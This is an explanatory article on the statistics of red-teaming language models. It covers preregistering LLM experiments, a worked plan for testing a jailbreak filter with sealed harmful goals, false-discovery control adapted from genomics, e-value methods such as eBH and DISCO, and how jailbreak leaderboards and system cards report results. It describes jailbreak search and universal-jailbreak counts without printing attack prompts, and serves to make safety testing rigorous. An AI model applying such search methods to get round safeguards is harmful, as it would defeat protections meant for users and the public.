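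Gringras used the wrong scorer despite the plan, but the plan left a public record of the right one. The main specification curve would not have revealed the problem, because the scorer is not one of the three choices it varies. Small curves generally have this weakness, since the analyst decides which choices to include.

Writing the plan in advance also did not reveal a problem with what the study measured. The 500 questions meant to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. They included no user opinion for the model to agree with. Gringras noticed this after data collection had begun, registered an addendum with 500 new questions, and kept the old ones as a test of factual recall.

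A plan can ensure that researchers use the questions they promised, but someone still has to read the questions to check that they measure what the researchers think they do. The mistake mattered because the replacement questions produced one of the study's most prominent results, that Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 changed in opposite directions. A skeptic could suspect that Gringras dropped a dull benchmark for a more interesting one.

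The public plan makes that suspicion easier to assess. Readers know that the questions were replaced, and they can see from the old questions alone that these do not measure sycophancy. This reason for the change does not depend on the results, as it would if a team dropped a benchmark because its scores looked strange.

Gringras's log of departures has nine entries, four of which describe points on which the final study matches the plan. The others include a different statistical model, a sixth language model, a mistake in setting the token limit, and the smaller specification curves. The log puts the planned and final versions side by side, which most of the badge-winning psychology studies did not do. But most entries do not give the reason for a change or what Gringras already knew about the results when making it.

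A second preregistration, for a follow-up experiment, called for test questions that the main study had not used. All 600 turned out to be in the main study's data. Gringras therefore did not run the registered tests and presents the follow-up as descriptive. This kind of downgrade is one of the more useful results of preregistration, because without the plan nobody outside the project would have known that the questions were supposed to be new.

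### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works in psychology partly because researchers cannot see participants' answers before recruiting them. But anyone can query a released language model hundreds of times, preregister the prompt that worked, and then present a rerun as the first test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their procedure on current models, preregister it along with rules for which future models qualify, and run the final test on the first qualifying model released afterward.

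The researchers tested the idea on two questions whose true answer was "no effect." In one, a model labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or AI, and the researchers assumed that humans had written them all. In the other, a model read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged whether the second day was lower in calories, which is true about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if it labeled at least 3 percent of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

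Most successful manipulations failed on the next model released. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 in the review task (74 percent, 95 percent interval 54 to 88 percent) and 32 of 44 in the diet task (73 percent, interval 58 to 84 percent). Even when the researcher chose the most promising configuration, the protocol blocked at least 60 percent. It also detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did.

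The tasks differ despite their similar percentages. By a count from the paper's results table, 76 percent of all usable diet results fell below the 53 percent threshold. Configurations that had worked on one model fell below it on the next model 73 percent of the time. Choosing a configuration because it had worked therefore gave almost no advantage, which suggests that most of these "manipulations" were luck. The threshold was also lenient. Thomas and colleagues give 59 percent as the level for statistical significance, and only 2 of the 184 usable results reached it.

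In the review task, about 12 percent of all results reached the threshold, but 26 percent of successful manipulations worked again on the next model, so some configurations seem to exploit a weakness that models share. The protocol cannot block these configurations, because a prompt that misleads every model will also mislead the next one.

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the plan, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the share blocked runs from 42 percent to over 99 percent, and it assumes that the seven results are independent even though they all come from a single change of model. The preregistered list of earlier models omitted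 GPT 5.4 because it was so new. This omission did not create the result, since starting from the previous model, GPT 5.3, which was on the list, gives five blocked out of five.

Waiting for a newer model is not a substitute for preregistration. Four of the six models released after the plan still produced a false effect under at least one configuration, so a researcher who was free to search could have found one. With preregistration, researchers could still register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that some registries block near-duplicate plans and others make every plan public after a delay.

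The median wait for a new model was about ten days, a short delay when testing a claim about language models in general. Suppose a red team believes that role-play weakens safety training. If it found the effect only by trying many prompts on one model, the effect will probably not replicate on the next model.

Testing a later model cannot settle a claim about one release. A red team might report that a particular product gives instructions for making a weapon. The next product may have different training and filters, so an attack that fails on it may still work on the old one, which people may still be using. The team needs new evidence about the same release, such as results on attack goals that played no part in developing the attack.

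### Registered predictions about which jailbreaks work

Even repeating the same training can change which attacks work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. They took models trained on 25 different collections of text, with three runs per collection that differed only in random seed. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, again with different seeds. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each.

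The prompts included 91 attack templates, each of which can be used with many different requests. The same template worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs that shared the initial training run and differed only in the seed for safety training, and in 27 percent of pairs that came from different initial runs on the same text. Some of the differences in which template worked best are noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, but noise affects both kinds of pair. The models had about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, so the exact percentages may not hold for commercial models.

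The researchers registered their predictions and their rules for interpreting the results before each experiment. They predicted that changing the training text would matter at least as much as changing the seed. Instead, a new training run on the same text lowered the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Because the prediction is on record, readers can rule out that the researchers designed the analysis to reach this conclusion.

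They also predicted that the difference between training runs would shrink steadily as models grew. Instead, it rose from 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters to 0.211 for 300 million, then fell to 0.171 for 1 billion. A paper without registered predictions could have reported only the drop from the smallest models to the largest.

The most useful rule concerned a change in safety training data. The researchers predicted that two models from the same initial run would still resemble each other after safety training on different data, with a correlation above 0.811. They agreed in advance that if the correlation was 0.788 or lower, they would limit their claim about training runs to models with the same safety data. The correlation was 0.558, so they limited the claim.

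Readers could still miss the failed prediction because it appears only in the appendices. The main text correctly reports a favorable result, that the difference between training runs reappears with the second set of safety data. The paper has a separate table of the registered predictions that are reported only in the appendices, and a careful reader of a preregistered study should look for such a table first.

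### What a plan for a language model has to specify

Standard preregistration forms in psychology leave out many of the choices in an experiment with a language model. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents that adds them. Researchers using it give the exact version of each model, its settings, its limits on time and output, and the full text of every prompt. If a model will judge the responses, they specify its version and instructions, and they decide in advance what to do with refusals and malformed answers.

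In the template, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried before writing the plan. Testing 15 wordings is fine, but readers should know that the registered one may have done best by chance. Researchers who plan to check their results on several models must name the models beforehand and report the results for all of them.

When an experiment has to change along the way, researchers can register the rule for changing it in advance, so that they respond to the data only as planned. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers commit to giving a model 500 more tokens of context if it gets fewer than 20 percent of pilot questions right.

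Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones, because expense no longer discourages researchers from running hundreds of versions. This answers the objection that an experiment costing a dollar and taking 30 seconds isn't worth preregistering. Publishing code is not a substitute, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal the versions that came before it. Vaccaro's paper is an argument with one demonstration, and it does not test whether researchers who use the template report fewer false findings. Unlike testing on an unreleased model, the questions about earlier attempts also rely on honest answers.

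Thomas and colleagues offer a shorter form. Its most distinctive entry is a rule for rejecting a model. In their own plan, they discarded a model's results if more than half of its outputs were unusable. Without such a rule, a researcher who disliked a result could decide afterward that the model was unsuitable.

### A worked plan for testing a defense

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a member of the public with 200 queries per goal will achieve fewer than 10 percent of harmful goals against a new filter. An independent red team could register the following plan.

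| Part of the plan | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The attack achieves 10 percent of goals or more |
| Target | One version of the model, filter and system prompt, with the settings ordinary users get |
| Goals | 140 in total: 40 for practice and 100 sealed, divided at random |
| Attacker's access | The public description of the filter and the responses an ordinary user would see |
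| Attacker's budget | 50,000 practice queries over ten days, then 200 for each sealed goal |
| Check on the attack | It must achieve at least 30 of the 40 practice goals with the filter off, or the test counts as uninformative |
| Scoring | A named judge flags responses; two people who know the subject must confirm each success |
| Reading limit | Up to 150 flagged responses per goal; a goal that reaches the limit unconfirmed counts against the filter |
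| Decision | The claim stands if the attack achieves at most 4 of the 100 sealed goals |

If the null hypothesis were correct and the true success rate were 10 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes on 100 goals would be 2.4 percent. The chance of five or fewer would be 5.8 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent level, so the limit is four. A filter with a true rate of 2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 3 percent about 82 percent of the time.

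The check with the filter off addresses the criticism that a plan cannot make a weak test strong. An attack that passes the check may still be too weak, since beating the filter may require a different approach, but the check rules out the most useless tests.

The plan contains no list of prompts, because a list would turn an adaptive attack into a fixed one. The attacker can change the wording, language, tactics and helper models after every reply. The plan fixes the budget and the stopping rule. The attack uses all 200 queries on every goal, even after the judge flags a response, because the flag may be a false positive.

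After practice, the team saves a copy of the attack program, including any notes it has stored, and restores that copy before each sealed goal. Otherwise, the program could use lessons from one goal on the next, and the 100 goals would not be independent trials. A real attacker would keep learning, so the practice budget has to be large enough to make up for this. Human attackers cannot forget what they have learned, so a test with them needs several people working separately and an analysis that groups the goals by attacker.

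Someone outside the red team keeps the 100 goals until the team has frozen the attack. The goals are harmful requests, so the team cannot publish them, but it can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone edited it. The people who confirm successes do not know which defense produced each response. Nobody counts the successes until the team has run the attack on every goal, so neither side can stop the test when the score favors it.

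If the filter fails and the developer repairs it after seeing which goals succeeded, the repaired version needs a new sealed set of goals. The developer should also disclose how many sealed tests it has run on the filter. A filter with a true attack success rate of 10 percent would pass a single test 2.4 percent of the time, but would pass at least one of ten independent tests about 21 percent of the time.

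When the team departs from its plan, it logs the date, the original plan, the change, the reason, and which results the person making the change had seen. It also logs the outcome with and without the change.

Suppose the attack achieves five of the 100 goals, so the filter fails. The developer then points out that its policy allows one of those five requests. Without that goal, the attack has achieved 4 of 99, the p-value is about 0.025 and the filter passes. The objection may be correct, but nobody had checked the other 95 goals for permitted requests. Under the plan, two people who have seen no responses check all 100 goals against the policy, and the report gives the result before and after any exclusions. If the filter passes in only one of the two results, the developer has not proved the claim.

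It would be better to check the goals before sealing them. Gringras would have avoided an addendum by reading the first set of sycophancy questions before registration. The plan should also require the team to record which model produced each response. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses after finding that they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the planned Gemini 3 Pro. If a provider changes the model or filter during a sealed test, the team should report the two parts separately and start again with new goals, because neither version was tested on all 100.

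## False discovery control: results in genomics and trials in automated testing

The plan in the previous section tests one attack program against one defense, but a red team that wants to know which of 1,000 transformations weaken a defense has no single hypothesis to register. Geneticists faced this problem on a much larger scale, because people's DNA differs at millions of places and any of them might affect a given disease. At first, researchers guessed which places to test, and many of their findings turned out to be false.

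### Candidate genes for depression

Before researchers could cheaply measure variation across the whole genome, they chose a few candidate genes on biological grounds and compared people with and without a disease on their versions of these genes. For depression, the favorite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants act on. The gene has common short and long versions, and early studies linked the difference to depression.

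Later studies disagreed. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links with depression and pooled the results for 26 of them. Seven of those 26 had pooled p-values below 0.05. Three of five pooled analyses of the short and long versions of the serotonin transporter gene were significant, and the power of the five ranged from 10.5 to 65.8 percent.

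Some researchers suggested that such genes mattered only for people under stress, which created a new set of possible analyses. Candidate-gene studies of this kind from 2000 to 2009 had a median sample of 345 people. Of the first reports of an effect, 96 percent were significant, compared with 27 percent of the attempts to replicate them.

Geneticists eventually tested the 18 most-studied depression genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They preregistered the analysis and used eight measures of depression, so that one poor definition could not explain a null result. For 16 of the genes, they could test a well-known variant. Only one of these variants passed a cut-off of 0.05 ÷ 16, on one of the eight measures, and its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. None of the variants had a significantly different effect on people who had experienced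 trauma or poverty. One gene, tested as a whole, was linked to depression in one data set but not in the other. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

Even with very badly measured data, the geneticists' samples would almost always have detected an effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have an even chance of finding it. The geneticists showed this with a simulation in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records. The result addresses a possible objection from defenders of the earlier findings, that large surveys measure depression badly.

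### A threshold for a million tests

A genome-wide association study measures hundreds of thousands of common variants in every participant and tests each one for a link with a trait. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, explain why such a study needs an unusually strict threshold. If a researcher picks one variant at random, tests only that one and gets a p-value of 0.05, there are no other tests to correct for. Believing the result would still be absurd, because almost no variant affects a given trait. What matters is the odds that a significant result is real:

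odds after the test = odds before the test × power ÷ significance level

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which ran an early large study in 2007, assumed odds of 1 to 100,000 that a tested association was real and a power of 50 percent. At the usual 5 percent level, a significant result would raise those odds to only 1 to 10,000. The consortium wanted odds of 10 to 1 in favor, which requires a level of 5 × 10⁻⁷. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, it reported 21 associations, and virtually all of them have replicated.

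The convention that followed is ten times stricter, at 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is a Bonferroni correction for a million tests (0.05 ÷ 1,000,000). The million first came from a 1996 argument that assumed 100,000 genes, five variants per gene and a separate test for each of a variant's two forms. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes, but estimates from real DNA gave a similar number of tests. People tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so tests of neighbors are partly redundant. The International HapMap Consortium found that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 6,000 such stretches, which gives 900,000 tests, and *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* used this reasoning to estimate 900,000 to 1,000,000. *Estimation of the multiple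 testing burden for genomewide association studies* estimated a million for Europeans and twice that for Africans.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto reached a similar answer using randomly labeled data. They took DNA data from about 3,000 British volunteers, labeled a random half of them as patients, tested 359,491 variants and recorded the smallest p-values, repeating this 10,000 times. Because the labels were random, every association was false, and a cut-off of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ would have kept the chance of any false finding at 5 percent. They estimated that the cut-off would be 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ if they had measured every variant in the genome. They recommend the stricter figure even for studies that measure fewer variants, because measuring fewer does not make any one of them more likely to matter.

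A strict threshold alone would have produced very few discoveries. In a study of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest evidence changed the odds of depression by only 4.4 percent. Detecting it with 80 percent power takes about 34,000 people at the 5 percent level and, by the standard formula, about 172,000 at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Geneticists therefore pooled their data and built national collections of DNA samples. *15 years of GWAS discovery* (Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of more than 5 million people that found about 12,000 variants, which together predict 40 percent of the variation in height.

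Geneticists also began retesting their best candidates on new participants and publishing the results for every variant, significant or not. Abdellaoui and colleagues counted 5,771 publications that had shared such results in a public catalog by November 2022. Other researchers can use the full results to pool studies, apply a different threshold, or look up a variant that the original paper did not mention. Because these changes happened together, we cannot tell from the history how much each one contributed.

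### Why the first estimate is usually too large

A variant with a small effect often needs luck to pass a strict threshold. A study therefore tends to overestimate the effects of the variants that pass, a bias that geneticists call the winner's curse. *The projack* gives the example of a psoriasis study that compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 other people. When the researchers tested ten of the most significant variants on 10,000 new people, all ten effects were smaller than before. If overestimates and underestimates had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been 1 in 1,024.

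Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured how much this bias matters. They collected 100 papers that had tried to replicate links between measurable traits and 1,652 regions of DNA. If the original effect estimates had been right, about 91 percent of the links should have replicated at the 5 percent level, but only 48 percent did. After correcting the estimates for selection, they predicted that 54 percent would replicate.

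The rest of the gap disappeared in the 39 papers that reported the sample size for each variant separately and used people of similar ancestry in both stages. In these papers, 457 of 707 links replicated, and the corrected estimates predicted 458. Palmer and Pe'er tested whether the better fit came merely from selecting a subset of the data, and found that random subsets with similar power rarely improved the fit as much. Both conditions also make sense, because a paper that gives only its maximum sample size overstates its power for any variant with missing data, and a marker that tracks the real cause in one population may not track it in another.

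A red team that ignores the winner's curse may wrongly dismiss a real effect. Suppose a transformation succeeds on 20 percent of goals during a search, compared with 5 percent for the plain wording, but the transformation's true rate is 12 percent. A team that plans its second test around the 20 percent figure would use about 73 new goals for each wording, expecting 80 percent power. The actual power would be about 33 percent, so the second test would probably miss the effect.

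Many genetic studies run a second stage but average its results with those of the first, which brings back part of the bias. Researchers can also correct the first estimate mathematically, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compares methods that need only published results. But *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies* warns that the kind of correction Palmer and Pe'er used can overcorrect, especially in small samples. A red team can usually collect new data, so it should report the success rate from the second stage alone.

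### When many effects are real

The million-test threshold limits the chance of even one false finding, but it can miss many real effects in a trait like height, which thousands of variants affect. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated relaxing this threshold tenfold, to 5 × 10⁻⁷. They found more real effects, but 18 percent of the additional findings were false in samples of about 20,000 people and 8 percent in samples of more than 120,000.

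They recommend keeping the strict threshold for smaller studies and for any study where each finding leads to expensive work, such as breeding animals to study one gene. For large studies with cheap follow-up, they think the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5 percent is a workable alternative.

The procedure needs an adjustment first, because one real effect can make dozens of neighboring variants significant. Suppose a study reports 100 variants, of which 95 lie in one region with a real effect and the other five are false findings, each in a separate region. Only 5 percent of the variants are false findings, but five of the six regions are. Chen and colleagues therefore group correlated variants and enter only the most significant one from each group into the procedure.

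Red teams have the same problem with paraphrases. If a search produces 95 wordings of one role-play trick that works and five unrelated tricks that don't, its list looks 95 percent accurate, even though five of the six tricks don't work. The team should group related wordings by a rule it fixes beforehand, then count tricks rather than wordings.

### What carries over to transformed prompts

Geneticists could agree on one threshold because the genome is finite and doesn't change while they study it. A genotyping chip also tests the same variants regardless of the first results. A red team can always write another prompt, and it usually bases the next one on the last reply. A red team could use random relabeling, as Dudbridge and Gusnanto did, to find the right threshold for a fixed library of transformations, but the result would not cover transformations outside the library.

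Applying the genetic threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ to red-team results would make little sense. It is so strict because perhaps one variant in 100,000 matters, and there is no reason to think that working transformations are that rare. Suppose a team compares a transformation with the plain wording on the same 100 goals, and the transformation achieves 20 goals that the plain wording does not, with no losses. The p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is strong evidence but misses the threshold. To pass, the transformation would have to gain 26 goals without losing any.

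Geneticists adjust the significance threshold to the study. *Variants in the FTO and CDKAL1 loci have recessive effects* used 3 × 10⁻⁹ because it covered about 15 million independent variants, many of them rare. *Genetic architecture of band neutrophil fraction in Iceland* divided 34 million variants into five classes by their likely effect on the body, with thresholds ranging from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the most promising class to 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the least. Multiplying each threshold by the number of variants in its class and adding the products still gives 0.05. A red team could likewise set a less strict threshold for its most plausible transformations, provided it sets all the thresholds before seeing results.

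The rest of the geneticists' approach does not depend on counting every possible test. Their second stage matches the earlier advice to search freely and then test the best candidates on new goals against the same release.

The team can also release a result for every transformation it tried. A table of goals, attempts and successes can leave out the prompts, which could help attackers. The experience of Palmer and Pe'er suggests that the table should also give the number of usable responses for each transformation, because crashes and cut-off replies may leave some with far fewer than planned.

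### E-values as bets

A drawback of separating search from confirmation is that the team has to decide when to stop searching. It also cannot drop weak candidates partway through confirmation and use their remaining queries on better ones without changing what the p-values mean. E-values, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, allow more flexibility.

Madras and colleagues explain an e-value as the amount a bettor ends up with after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. A large final sum is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

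For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a transformation succeeds on at most 10 percent of attempts. A tester could start with $1, triple the money after each success, and keep seven-ninths of it after each failure. If the true success rate is 10 percent, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. After four successes in ten attempts, the tester has 3⁴ × (7/9)⁶, or about $18. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore check the results after every attempt and decide whether to continue.

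Testers can also convert p-values into e-values with a formula called a calibrator:

e-value = κ × p^(κ − 1)

κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. If a second batch of new responses also gives a p-value of 0.01, the tester multiplies the two e-values and gets 25.

### The eBH rule

The eBH rule is a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. The tester sorts K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k at which

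k × (kth largest e-value) ÷ K ≥ 1 ÷ α

where α is the target FDR. The rule then rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. With ten hypotheses and a target of 10 percent, the kth e-value must be at least 100 ÷ k.

| Rank | e-value | Required | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | No |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | No |
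| 6 | 5 | 16.7 | No |
| 7 | 3 | 14.3 | No |
| 8 | 1.5 | 12.5 | No |
| 9 | 0.6 | 11.1 | No |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 | No |

The rule rejects three hypotheses. If the fifth e-value had also been 20, it would have met its requirement, and the rule would have rejected five.

Unlike ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg, eBH controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on each other. When it rejects k of K hypotheses, each false rejection adds 1/k to the share of rejections that are false. Every rejected hypothesis has an e-value of at least K ÷ (αk), so 1/k is at most (α ÷ K) times that e-value. The expected e-value of a true null hypothesis is at most 1, and there are at most K true nulls, so the expected share of false rejections is at most α. Expected values add even when the e-values are correlated, which makes eBH suitable for transformed prompts.

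The rule requires stronger evidence in return. If each e-value comes from a single p-value with κ = 0.5, the top hypothesis in the table needs a p-value of at most 0.000025 to be rejected alone, compared with 0.01 under Benjamini-Hochberg. Madras and colleagues recover some of this loss with a "boosted" version, which multiplies the e-values by a factor that the tester can justify from the e-values' known distribution.

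### Automated searches with and without eBH

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried eBH on five existing kinds of automated search, in which an AI agent looks for patterns in another model's behavior. In the simplest, the agent asks the target model to describe itself. In the most elaborate, the agent keeps a research log and uses the log to plan its queries. In all five, the agent decides what counts as a pattern without a statistical test.

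To add eBH, the researchers gave half of the queries to the search and used the other half to test the patterns it proposed, much like the geneticists' two stages. Nobody has a list of a model's true patterns, so they estimated the FDR by retesting each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

Without eBH, the average FDR was roughly 40 percent or more for every kind of search, but it varied greatly from case to case. In a task about recipes, one search method had an FDR of 8 percent when a Claude model ran it and 83 percent when a Gemini model did. A search method that worked well in one case may therefore be unreliable in another.

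With eBH and a target of 10 percent, the average FDR fell to around the target. On text tasks, the same search method returned an average of 7.5 patterns per run without eBH, of which 3.1 passed the retest, and 2.7 with eBH, of which 2.6 passed. Across all the searches, eBH reduced true discoveries by an average of 36 percent. Some of that loss presumably comes from giving the search only half the queries.

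Control was not perfect on every task. Four of the five searches still had FDRs of 17 to 29 percent when used to find situations in which a model mostly draws right-handed people. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the proposed patterns were too unclear to test properly.

### How DISCO recovers lost discoveries

The eBH rule also loses power when a team does not know how many hypotheses it will test, because the team has to fix K in advance, usually at the most its budget allows. If the team in the table had allowed for 40 hypotheses and tested only ten, the top e-value would have needed to reach 400, and the team would have rejected nothing.

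Using the actual number of transformations tested is unsafe if the results influenced that number. Suppose a team tests useless transformations one at a time and stops as soon as one passes the eBH rule for the number tested so far. Its bet on the kth transformation pays 10 × k dollars with probability 1 ÷ (10 × k) and nothing otherwise, so each e-value is valid. If the team tests up to ten transformations, the chance of a false discovery is about 26 percent instead of the intended 10 percent.

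Madras and colleagues designed a method called DISCO to avoid this problem. It works as follows:

1. An AI agent chooses a pattern to test, either a new one or one that it has already tested.
2. The agent sends the target model a batch of new prompts for that pattern.
3. A statistical test gives a p-value, and the calibrator converts it to an e-value.
4. DISCO multiplies the pattern's running e-value by the new one. It stops testing the pattern once the running value reaches a cap, set at 50 in the experiments, or after a fixed number of batches, set at three.
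5. When the queries run out, DISCO applies eBH with K equal to the number of patterns actually tested.

In the basic version, the agent that chooses patterns never sees the target's responses or the exact e-values. It sees only which broad range each running value falls in. This limits how much a lucky result can influence the number of patterns tested, and the researchers can calculate the remaining effect:

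FDR ≤ α × A + M × H

A is the highest expected e-value of a useless pattern that stays below the cap, M is the largest possible number of patterns, and H is the chance that a useless pattern reaches the cap. If A were 0.8 and M × H were 0.03, running eBH at 10 percent would guarantee an FDR of at most 11 percent. Running it at 8.75 percent would lower that limit to 10 percent.

The experiments used a less strict guarantee, which the researchers calculate after each run. It holds only if no useless pattern has reached the cap, which they expect to be true about 97 percent of the time.

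The table gives the average number of discoveries per run that passed the retest, with a target FDR of 10 percent.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing search with eBH added | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Batch-by-batch search, K fixed at the maximum | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Batch-by-batch search, accepting any e-value above 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Comparing the second and third methods, which are the most alike, gives the best estimate of what DISCO gains by using the actual number of patterns. DISCO found over 60 percent more true patterns, with an estimated FDR of about 1 percent or less. Hiding the details from the agent did not seem to hurt performance. On text tasks, the basic version found 8.9 true patterns per run, while a version that showed the agent exact e-values, and had a weaker guarantee as a result, found 5.3.

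The last method in the table has no FDR guarantee, but its estimated FDR was also about 1 percent. In a separate simulation where real patterns were rare, its FDR exceeded the target while DISCO's did not. As with genetic variants, a lenient threshold does much more harm when few of the hypotheses are true than when many are.

### From recipes to jailbreaks

None of these experiments involved harmful requests or defenses. The text tasks tested when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English and when it avoids hedging words. The image tasks concerned right-handed people, mirror-image patterns and the colors of cats. On the mirror-image task, which the researchers call unusual, DISCO found about one true pattern per run, fewer than most of the uncorrected searches found. Jailbreak patterns that work against a strong defense could be just as hard to guess.

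DISCO is also designed to find failure modes. Many red teams instead look for a single working jailbreak, which needs confirmation rather than an e-value. A failure mode that DISCO reports might hold only for prompts written the way the agent writes them. The proof also assumes that each response depends only on the current prompt. A provider would violate this assumption by restricting an account after suspicious requests or by updating its filter during the test.

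Judge errors are a more serious threat, because the guarantee requires valid p-values. Software can count the words in a recipe, but a red team needs a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. Suppose a transformation never truly succeeds but produces garbled text, and the judge wrongly counts 30 percent of it as successful. In the betting example above, nine judged successes in 30 attempts give an e-value of about 100. After 60 attempts at the same rate, the e-value is about 10,000. A retest with the same judge would confirm the false finding.

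As with Benjamini-Hochberg, such errors can also change whether other hypotheses are rejected. If they raise the e-value of 8 in the eBH table to 100, eBH also rejects the hypothesis with an e-value of 20, although its data have not changed.

If the judge makes errors equally often on a transformation and on the plain wording, the errors reduce the power of the comparison without creating false discoveries. But transformations change the style of the responses, so a team cannot assume equal error rates.

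The safest remedy is to have people label the responses used in the statistical test. If 20 candidates reach the confirmation stage with 50 responses each, people would have to read 1,000 responses. A team that cannot do this can build the judge's errors into the null hypothesis. If the judge passes at most 35 percent of failed attempts, a transformation with a true success rate of 10 percent could have a judged rate as high as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35, or 41.5 percent. The team would test against a null rate of 41.5 percent instead of 10 percent, and would miss any working transformation whose judged rate was below 41.5 percent.

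## What developers and independent testers disclose

Readers can correct for these errors only if testers publish the necessary numbers. Three public rankings show how much testers were disclosing in the second half of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the nonprofit FAR.AI combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, collects results from 17 benchmarks and 19 public contests run by the company. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index covering 56 models.

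The table compares FAR.AI's technical report with the tracker's main page and the introduction to the index. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis describe their methods more fully elsewhere, so "absent" in the last two columns means only that readers of the headline results will not see the item.

| Item | Timm and colleagues, technical report | Gray Swan, main page | Artificial Analysis, introduction |
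|---|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | Disclosed: 360 | Absent | Absent |
| Attacks and attempts | Disclosed: 1,500 attacks | Partly: 5.7 million attempts in the latest contest, no figure for benchmarks | Partly: five evaluations, one using "common adversarial techniques" |
| How attempts are combined | Disclosed: an attack counts if it achieves 75 percent of the goals in a domain | Disclosed: breaks per attempt | Partly: an average that gives refusals extra weight |
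| Judge and its error | Disclosed: checked on 600 human labels | Absent | Absent |
| Uncertainty intervals | Partly: for jailbreak counts and judge errors | Absent | Absent |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Results not reported | Partly: some attacks held back, number not given | Partly: a promise to publish every result | Absent |
| Plan fixed in advance | Absent | Absent | Absent |

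FAR.AI has now published its thresholds and scoring rules, so readers can check later editions against them. That gives those editions some of the benefit of preregistration, as long as FAR.AI does not change the rules after seeing new results.

The weighting in the Artificial Analysis index is an analytic choice that can decide a ranking. Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and answers 90 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 99 percent and answers 70 percent. The first model has the higher average only if refusals count for less than about 69 percent of the score. The index also tests commercial models with their filters on and open models without any. This matches what an attacker would face, but the ranking therefore compares whole products with models alone.

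System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, can be much briefer on this subject, at least in their summaries. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak." This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. The summary also omits the number of attempts, so readers cannot use the rule of three to work out how common a missed jailbreak might be. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable.

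### How a judge's errors affect FAR.AI's results

FAR.AI discloses enough detail for readers to check some of its conclusions. It calls an attack a universal jailbreak if the attack achieves at least 75 percent of the 72 goals in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

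The gap between the weaker and stronger models is too large for chance to explain. Even the difference between 18 and zero has a p-value of about 0.000008, which is still very small after correcting for the six possible comparisons among four models. This calculation treats the attacks as independent, although many share techniques. False positives are not a serious problem either, because the judge wrongly passed 2.3 percent of failed attacks in the labeled sample. That rate would add about two successes out of 72, far short of the 54 an attack needs.

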